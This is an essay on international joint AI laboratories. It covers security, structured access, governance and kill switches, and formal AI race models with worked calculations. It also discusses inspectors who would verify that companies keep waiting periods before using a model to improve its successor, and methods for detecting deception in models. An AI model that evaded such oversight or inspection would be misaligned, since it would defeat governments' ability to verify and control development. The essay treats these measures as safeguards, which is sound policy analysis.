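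Biologists have faced this problem before. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on combining DNA from different organisms and the 2011 dispute over experiments that made bird flu more contagious. Neither is a strong precedent for secrecy. At Asilomar, scientists mainly agreed on how to contain risky experiments. In the bird flu case, American government advisers asked two journals to leave out details but changed their minds a few months later, and both papers appeared in full.

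Structured access is a compromise between publishing a model and denying outsiders any use of it. Suppose a virologist in Nairobi wants to use the laboratory's best model to study a new strain of flu. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a system in which she would prove her identity and send her questions over a monitored connection. She would never have a copy of the model, and the laboratory could end her access if she asked how to make the virus more contagious.

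Monitoring requests would mostly inconvenience honest users. Suppose users send a million requests, ten of them from someone building a weapon. A filter that stopped 99 percent of the dangerous requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones would probably catch all ten, but it would also stop about 10,000 harmless requests. A virologist would have more trouble than a historian, because her questions look more like dangerous ones. She would also have to show unpublished ideas to a laboratory that might employ her competitors. Once the laboratory replaced the model she had used, other scientists could not check her work unless it kept old versions for reviewers.

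*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers giving a copy of the model to a licensed company or agency in each member country. This would reassure members that nobody could cut them off, but it would be very hard to do securely. If nine countries each had a copy, and each copy had an independent 10 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be 61 percent:

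1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

Forethought would encrypt the model and divide it among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could open it. With the same odds of theft for each part, the chance that thieves would get six or more in a year is about 1 in 16,000. The real risk would be higher, because one flaw in shared software could expose all nine parts at once. Dividing the model protects it only in storage, because the founders have to put it back together on a working computer to use it, and spies would look for it there.

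*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also suggests that a laboratory might publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, once more capable models exist. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after a better one comes out, so the laboratory should first find out whether defences have improved or whether equally capable models are already public.

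### The secure site

MAGIC would rely for its security on biometric locks, guards and computers with no internet connection. The scientists would work in separate groups and accept checks on their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and after leaving they could not work on similar AI projects elsewhere. A researcher who joined at 30 would in effect be choosing an employer for life. Many good people would refuse, and some who accepted might stay only because they had nowhere else to go.

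Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the American military kept the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military hid the project from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists exploded a close copy in 1949.

An international laboratory would also have to decide whose intelligence service should vet the staff. If the Americans did it, other members might suspect them of spying or of keeping out critics. If every country vetted its own citizens, the laboratory would be only as secure as the weakest service's vetting. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries as founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. This is a sensible start, but it makes the project look much less international to India or Brazil.

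Private companies are not obviously safer. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none met the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. A company may need help from its own government's security agencies to resist foreign spies.

The MAGIC proposal concedes that a single secretive site could slow safety research. It would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead, although this would make security harder. It would also let many countries join the ban on training outside MAGIC, while allowing far fewer into the most sensitive research. This division is reasonable, but countries that joined only the ban would have to trust research they could not see.

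A laboratory could share its safety methods and keep the rest of its research secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) offers a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States shared information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did not want anyone else to lose control of a bomb. Similarly, no government today would benefit if a rival lost control of its AI.

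A safety method is harder to separate from an AI model than a lock is from a bomb. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of researchers who make a model easier to understand by getting the same abilities out of a smaller one. Someone else could then apply the technique to the largest models and make them far more capable. The laboratory would therefore have to review its safety papers before publication, and its reviewers would sometimes hold back a paper that could have prevented an accident.

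### Companies and their staff

A company that lends its model to the AI Safety Project risks having a copy stolen. Researchers could also train an imitation on the model's answers or learn how the company built it. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting the project's membership and limiting what each researcher sees. They also note that outsiders can develop many tests over an ordinary online connection. Both they and Chatham House say that older models may be enough for some other research. Companies would agree more readily to share older models, though these might not have the newest model's faults.

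Forethought would pay companies for their help. A contractor would get to use far more chips than it could afford, which might persuade a company to take part even if it would never lend its best model for inspection. However, the project would then depend on that company's staff and methods, and changing contractors would be difficult. Belfield would make companies partners, who could share the cost but would also expect some influence. MAGIC's members would outlaw the companies' frontier work. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether that is politically feasible, and the American government seems unlikely to agree while its companies are ahead.

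Like Chatham House, Ho and colleagues worry that an international project would draw safety researchers away from the leading companies. They would let researchers keep their company jobs and work part-time for the project. This would reduce the loss, but someone who also worked for OpenAI could hardly examine an unreleased Anthropic model. Part-time staff could develop general methods, while permanent employees handled confidential models. The project might also attract scientists who had never worked on safety. Its director should publish how many recruits came from companies' safety teams and how many from elsewhere, because if nearly all came from those teams, the project would add few new safety researchers.

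### When partners fall out

Moscow's formal cooperation with CERN began in 1967, during the Cold War, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). It continued through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Because of the war in Ukraine, CERN ended its cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. Russia had never been a member state, so the Council did not have to expel it. Each country had a five-year agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice, and the Council let both expire.

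Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today. Several hundred belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an international organisation. CERN kept its separate agreement with that institute. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that around 90 other Russians moved to new institutes and could continue working at CERN. CERN's researchers disagreed about the decision. Some wanted to condemn the war, while others hoped that science could keep communication open.

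CERN lost money and expertise, but the departing physicists took nothing dangerous with them. An AI laboratory could cancel a country's access to its computers in minutes, but the country's researchers would still know the training methods they had learned, and someone might have copied a model. Before admitting a country, the laboratory would need to decide what that country could safely keep if relations broke down. This is a strong argument for starting even friendly countries on structured access.

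Allies can also have serious disputes. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, a fellow NATO member, from the F-35 programme because it had bought Russian air defence missiles. Turkish companies were making more than 900 parts for the aircraft, and the Pentagon expected to spend over $500 million on finding other suppliers.

The fusion experiment ITER has kept its members together: the EU, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Russia still has a role despite EU sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026). One likely reason is that members contribute mostly parts instead of money. Russia built one of the reactor's ring-shaped magnets, which reached France in early 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine. Without Russia, the other members would have had to find another manufacturer for its parts.

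This way of sharing the work has also made ITER slow and expensive. Every member wants its own industry to learn about fusion, so factories in different countries make sections of the same component. Some sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel did not fit together precisely enough and needed repairs. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they hoped to switch the reactor on in 2016. In 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034 and estimated the extra cost at €5 billion. An AI laboratory that replaced its chips every four years would have to replace them four times during a delay that long.

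An AI laboratory would be easier to break up than ITER, because one country's chips can usually replace another's. The main exceptions are in the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every factory for the most advanced chips needs, so other members would hesitate to expel the Netherlands. Forethought and Belfield both expect allies to use this kind of leverage to get into an American project, but Belfield doubts that Asian allies would push hard, because they rely on the United States to defend them.

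### Washington and Beijing

The designs differ most on China. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because both governments see frontier AI as a strategic asset and the risk of espionage is high. Hausenloy and colleagues hope both countries would champion MAGIC, and suggest Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder. To make Chinese participation more likely, it also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

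After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

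An incident channel is useful and requires little of either government, since each can decide what to report. A joint laboratory would require each to show the other some of its best methods. Two governments that have not put even a sentence about military decisions in writing are far from ready for that.

Rendall and colleagues compare an international monopoly to the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs. China could make a similar objection to MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, since it would have to stop training frontier models while American companies were ahead.

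Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if a monopoly is impossible. As a first step, they would bring Chinese experts into existing international forums. The testing network NAAIMES would be a natural choice, because its members already know how to run tests together and China is not among them. The members and the Chinese experts could begin by testing public models, as the network did in its first exercise, so neither side would have to reveal secrets.

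### Power in one body

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a CERN for AI could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history. In the worst case, an oppressive government might gain control of it. The danger depends on the design. Governments could ignore a badly run AI Safety Project, and researchers could leave it. Neither would be possible with MAGIC, because work on the most advanced AI would be illegal everywhere else. The MAGIC proposal promises to share the benefits among all members but does not explain how they would vote.

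Abecassis and colleagues think that having members with different interests offers some protection, because a group of countries would find it harder than a single government to withhold a technology from everyone else. This is plausible if no member dominates, but in Forethought's plan one member does.

The United States would own 52 percent of Intelsat for AGI. The other eight founders would own 15 percent between them, cooperative outsiders would receive 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone and block any proposal from the others. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

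Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and votes were allocated by the remaining shares only, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could reach two-thirds without allies. Only the rule about the founders' consent would then restrain it, and Forethought's draft treaty omits that rule.

Forethought also wants kill switches in the data centres, with access for the leaders of all nine founding countries, in case the United States tries to take over. Half the chips would be on American soil, where soldiers could disconnect the switches, so the switches in other countries would be a better safeguard. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand's prime minister could stop the entire project, and so could a hacker who stole New Zealand's codes. Requiring any three founders to act together would make both much less likely.

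## Whether a joint laboratory would slow an AI race

Some people would accept the cost of an international laboratory, and the power it would concentrate, if it slowed the AI race. They usually have several effects in mind, and a laboratory could produce one of them without the others:

- Fewer competitors: developers that join the laboratory stop racing each other.
- Shared gains: if all members profit from a breakthrough, coming second costs them less.
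- Better knowledge of rivals' work: developers who can see what others are doing have less reason to rush out of fear.
- Common safety standards: if everyone has to pass the same tests, nobody gains time by skipping them.
- Less commercial pressure: a laboratory with public funding does not have to launch a product before a competitor does.

Speed matters because safety research takes time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain this using the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's idea that a developer is safe as long as it could safely handle a more capable model than the best one it has. Suppose safety researchers need 18 months with one generation of models to learn how to control the next. If the next generation arrives after six months, they have done a third of the work. Racing also makes it harder for developers to hold a model back when the safety research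 for it is behind.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models some of these ideas mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions.

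The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second-best by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore overtake if

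s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level it can, which is min(1, Δ/e). This equals Δ/e unless its lead is large enough to allow complete safety, a level of 1.

For example, suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8, the second team has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just below 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 from losing. With an enmity of 1, the leader would have to lower its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80 percent.

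### Four, five and six teams

When µ and e are both 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so its expected safety equals its average lead. If n teams' capabilities fall at random on a line from 0 to 1, they divide it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. The lead is one of these pieces, so expected safety is 1/(n + 1).

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result by integrating over all possible leads. Their formula for the chance of disaster, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), becomes n/(n + 1) when µ and e are both 1. The last column of the table uses their formula for lower enmity.

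| Teams | Expected safety, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 67.2% |
| 6 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 71.7% |

If there are five leading developers and enmity is 1, a merger between two of them would reduce the chance of disaster by 3.3 percentage points, but a joint laboratory that entered as a sixth developer would increase it by 2.4 points.

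These percentages are high because the model assumes that a leader with a very small lead takes almost no precautions, and that the race has a single finish line. They should not be read as forecasts, since real companies also fear lawsuits, regulators and losing customers. The model is more useful for comparing the effects of changes. Halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster among five teams by 16 percentage points, a larger effect than adding or removing one team.

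### Merging rivals or adding one

People use "joint laboratory" both for proposals that would reduce the number of teams in the race and for proposals that would increase it. MAGIC and Belfield's partnership would reduce it by absorbing the existing frontier projects. CFG's laboratory and the bridge-power partnership would add to it, because they would build new models while the American and Chinese companies carried on. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams as the most helpful way to reduce their number, and in their model this reason for a joint laboratory doesn't apply to one that adds a team.

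It also matters which teams merge. When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Suppose there are five teams, and a merged team is as capable as the better of its two parts. If the fourth and fifth teams merge, the leader's margin stays the same and so does the danger. If the first and second merge, their closest rival is the former third team, so the average lead doubles from one sixth to one third and the chance of disaster falls from 83 to 67 percent. Merging Europe's smaller AI companies might make good business sense, but only a merger near the top would reduce the pressure on the leader.

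The same reasoning applies when a sixth team joins the race. The leader's margin doesn't change if the new team finishes third or lower, and the average margin stays the same if it finishes first. The added danger comes entirely from the one case in six where the new team finishes second. It then halves the leader's average margin, and the chance of disaster rises from 71 to 86 percent.

### Europe as a sixth team

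Europe's political leaders want Europe to compete in the AI race. At the end of the Paris summit where governments launched EFAI, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (Hürriyet Daily News). Von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where it was most dangerously dependent. EFAI's founders call its research "sovereign" for the same reason.

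Fear of losing access to American models is a respectable reason for a government to build a laboratory, since asking American developers to merge would not remove that risk. But the laboratory would be an additional team, so its supporters should not also claim that it would reduce the number of competitors.

EFAI is unlikely to do much harm in this respect, because it will have too little money to come second. CFG's laboratory is a greater concern because CFG designed it to match the leading companies, so it could end up just behind the leader if it worked as planned. The safety argument for a European laboratory therefore weakens as the laboratory becomes more competitive, unless it makes the race less dangerous in some other way.

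Sharing gains could slow a race by lowering enmity. If a losing team can expect half as much as the winner, enmity is 0.5. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the same model to companies that promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits. A joint laboratory could distribute its profits among its members, as CFG proposes, but paying dividends to Germany and Estonia would not lower the enmity between OpenAI and Google. To lower enmity between competitors, the laboratory would have to share its gains with the companies and countries it was racing against, and they would have to share theirs with it.

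European planners have paid little attention to whether a joint laboratory would slow an AI race. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, aims to show how Europe could gain economic strength and more control over its future. It leaves the distribution of gains from AI outside its scope, though it describes the question as important.

Talk of winning could raise enmity. If a European laboratory enters a race among five teams with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 72 percent. If enmity also rises to 0.6 because governments come to see each other's success as more of a threat, the chance rises to 76 percent, so the change in attitude adds about as much risk as the extra team.

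### What a newcomer could do for safety

A newcomer might still make the race safer by setting an example. Anthropic added a competitor when it entered the field in 2021, and its chief executive defends that decision with an argument a public laboratory could also use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts good staff and its competitors copy its practices to keep their own. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

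Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He also thinks that even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough.

A European laboratory would have a weaker position in the labour market than Anthropic, but it might cause less acceleration. If it published a good way to detect deception in models, companies could adopt the method without feeling threatened by the laboratory's products. It would not need to train the world's best model to develop such a method. In the 2013 model, however, a careful team that loses has no effect, so the laboratory's example would help only if it changed what the likely winners do.

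The assumption that only the winner's safety counts is too strict. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race with many rounds, in which careless developers move faster but may suffer a disaster and lose everything they have gained. Careful developers pay for precautions but may outlast a careless rival. For instance, a company that lets its booking agent leak patients' records could lose its hospital customers to a slower competitor. In such a race, a newcomer with a good safety record could attract customers as well as win arguments about safety.

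The 2013 model also gives an estimate of how far enmity would have to fall to offset the danger of adding a team. With an enmity of 1, six teams are exactly as dangerous as five if enmity falls by one seventh, to about 0.86. The reduction has to apply between all the teams, which makes it harder to achieve than its size suggests. A friendly laboratory in Europe would have to make Anthropic and OpenAI less hostile to each other, and do the same for American and Chinese companies.

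Another argument for building a new frontier laboratory is diplomatic. A country that has one can offer in negotiations to slow its own work, and it has experts who can tell whether other countries are keeping their promises. Without one, European governments might have to accept whatever the United States and China agree between themselves.

Europe already has a large market, the AI Act and ASML's chip-making machines, which may give it more influence over the United States than a laboratory whose model was two generations behind the American ones. Owning a laboratory could also make governments less willing to agree to limits. A cap at today's level would suit the leaders, who have already reached it, but a government that had just spent €30 billion on catching up would see it as an attempt to keep Europe behind. European governments would push for restraint only if they wanted it more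 than they wanted their laboratory to succeed.

### When information helps

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. This seems to weaken the case for a laboratory meant to show rivals what the others are doing. The table applies their formulas to five teams. When the importance of skill is listed as 3, the maximum capability µ is 3, so a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety.

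| Enmity | Importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

Developers almost inevitably know roughly how capable their own models are, so the last two columns matter most. When enmity is high and skimping on safety gives a team a large advantage, learning about rivals makes no difference to the danger. With lower enmity, learning about rivals reduces the danger by 5 points, but when skill matters more, it doubles the danger. A strong team that knows nothing about its rivals assumes it is probably ahead and takes few risks. If it sees a strong rival close behind, it cuts back on safety.

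Companies already know a good deal about their relative positions from released models and public tests. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". More exact rankings from a joint laboratory would add little useful knowledge, and might show the company in second place that it could take the lead by being reckless for a month.

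Some information has a different effect because it allows rivals to make agreements. The teams in the 2013 model cannot make agreements, so they have none to check. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan (2026) summarises in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A firm that has agreed to slow down wants to know that its rival is doing the same. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research harder, so the information needed for an agreement may be scarcest when the race is most intense.

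### What later models change

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a more detailed model. It covers the period after AI can automate AI engineering and before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Reaching the more advanced AI earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's value.

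Gan takes some inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies race through this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's results are therefore also illustrative.

| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
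| Four or five racing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories with no reward for being early | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

More competitors again make the race more dangerous, but this model also shows why each laboratory refuses to slow down. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total danger. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if

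V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is their impatience, 0.25 percent a month. The term κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If all three decided together, they would accept any delay worth at least 0.25 percent. A laboratory deciding alone therefore turns down many delays that would benefit all three.

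The prize contributes 7.5 of the 8.3 points, which supports the claim about commercial pressure. But a public laboratory that did not care about the prize would leave the others competing for it. The pressure on all of them would fall only if laboratories merged or agreed to share the prize. The prize's exact importance is also uncertain because it depends on the order of Gan's changes. Removing the prize first eliminates most of the excess danger, but removing it accounts for only 39 percent of the reduction if Gan first makes each laboratory take full account of the danger its own research causes.

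A common safety standard that does not limit speed reduces the danger considerably, but laboratories offset part of the gain by racing harder. When Gan requires every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. The laboratories respond to the lower danger by raising the share of compute they spend on capabilities from 50 to 75 percent.

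Gan's conclusion about openness is more hopeful than that of the 2013 model. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Published findings differ from a ranking because they give the company in second place everything the leader knows. The slowdown depends on no laboratory keeping its research private, and Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals who could read the findings. A single open laboratory such as EFAI would not have this effect, because its secretive rivals would not share their findings in return.

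The effect of a newcomer also depends on where its resources come from. Gan assumes that each new laboratory brings its own compute. He also cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more competitors shifts more of it towards speed. Europe falls somewhere between the two. New power stations and data centres would add to the world's compute, but a European laboratory would hire from the same small group of researchers and buy chips from the same factories as its competitors.

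More competition can improve some results. Gan finds that if each additional laboratory adds its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down as their number grows, although the total danger still rises in every case he calculates. In *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams can make the outcome safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that does not need to take risks.

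All these models assume that the race continues. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses another model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A state that believes it would probably lose control of such a system has no reason to build it first. Governments that disagree about the risk will also disagree about stopping, and joint research could help by giving them a shared estimate of that risk.

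### The proposals to slow down

In 2026, people inside the leading companies began to ask for slower development. In July, 1,171 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought AI might soon automate AI research and wrote that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing this work.

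In September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and seeking cooperation with China while keeping export controls. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported him but policymakers were divided. On 29 September, the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the pace of development, so Gan expects it to make AI somewhat safer without slowing the race.

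On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control of the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait. Lotz reports that it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

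Giving up six weeks is a sacrifice when competitors are only months behind. But in Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down achieves much less than a rule that slows every laboratory, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is better seen as a trial of the method. If the company trained four such models a year, it would wait only eight weeks in total.

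Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They also write that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, which is a fair objection to merging the leading companies. Fewer teams come out as safer in the race models because those models omit what the last remaining team might do with its power.

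Critics doubt that companies can set their own limits. In a commentary on the OpenAI essay, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is harsh, but limits that companies can raise whenever they judge their own safeguards sufficient would not restrain them much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks why the head of the leading company should set everyone's pace.

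### What a joint laboratory could add

These proposals try to give separate companies a common rule, which is the most effective remedy in Gan's model, and they do not depend on a joint laboratory. But a common rule needs measurements, inspectors and people whom rival companies and governments can trust. A joint laboratory could supply these without entering the race if it were a safety centre rather than another frontier developer.

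A joint laboratory could start by finding out what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10. Kaplan of Anthropic has objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it.

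A joint laboratory could settle part of this dispute by experiment. Every few months, it could pay writers and scientists for thousands of pages of new text, keep the text secret and measure the perplexity of each company's models on it. It could then give the same models difficult tasks in programming and biology and check whether perplexity predicted the results. If two models with the same perplexity differed greatly in their ability to find software flaws, governments would know they needed another measure before writing a limit into law.

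The laboratory could also check whether companies observe the waiting periods. Suppose the law requires 60 days, and a company finishes training a new model on 1 March. The company registers a digital fingerprint of the model, and until 30 April inspectors look at the records of its research computers to see whether anyone is using the model to improve the next one. Anthropic already works with evaluators who have access like that of employees. If a joint laboratory employed such evaluators at every company, the evaluators would depend less on the companies they were watching, which would partly answer Karpf's question.

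The inspectors should report as little as possible about how capable each model is. To keep an agreement, a company only needs to know that its rivals are waiting and below the limit. Withholding their scores could also reduce risk-taking, since in the 2013 model, knowing that it is a close second can tempt a team to take risks. A short public statement of whether a company has complied would be enough. If it has not, governments could ask for the details.

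This work would be cheap compared with training frontier models. CFG assumes each employee costs €500,000 a year, so 300 researchers and inspectors would cost €150 million a year. They would also need chips for experiments and tests, but the governments behind EFAI could afford both the staff and the chips.

A laboratory that built frontier models could still help slow the race if its members bound it to an agreement on the pace of development. Its convention could forbid it to train models above the common limit and require it to observe the same waiting periods as companies. The members could go further and promise to pause its work whenever the leading American and Chinese developers paused theirs. They would have to put these commitments in writing before the laboratory had a promising model, because afterwards its staff and home governments would have the same reasons to continue as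 other developers and their governments.

Merging the leading companies would probably slow the race more, but it is also much harder. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its outside investors would expect compensation for giving up the chance to win. Inspectors need less from a company, though they still need permission or a legal right to enter. The AI Office can demand information about models sold in the EU, but it cannot easily observe what a company does with an unreleased model in California. To observe this, a joint laboratory would need the American government's support, which the employees asked for in July. It would also need China's agreement to inspect Chinese developers.
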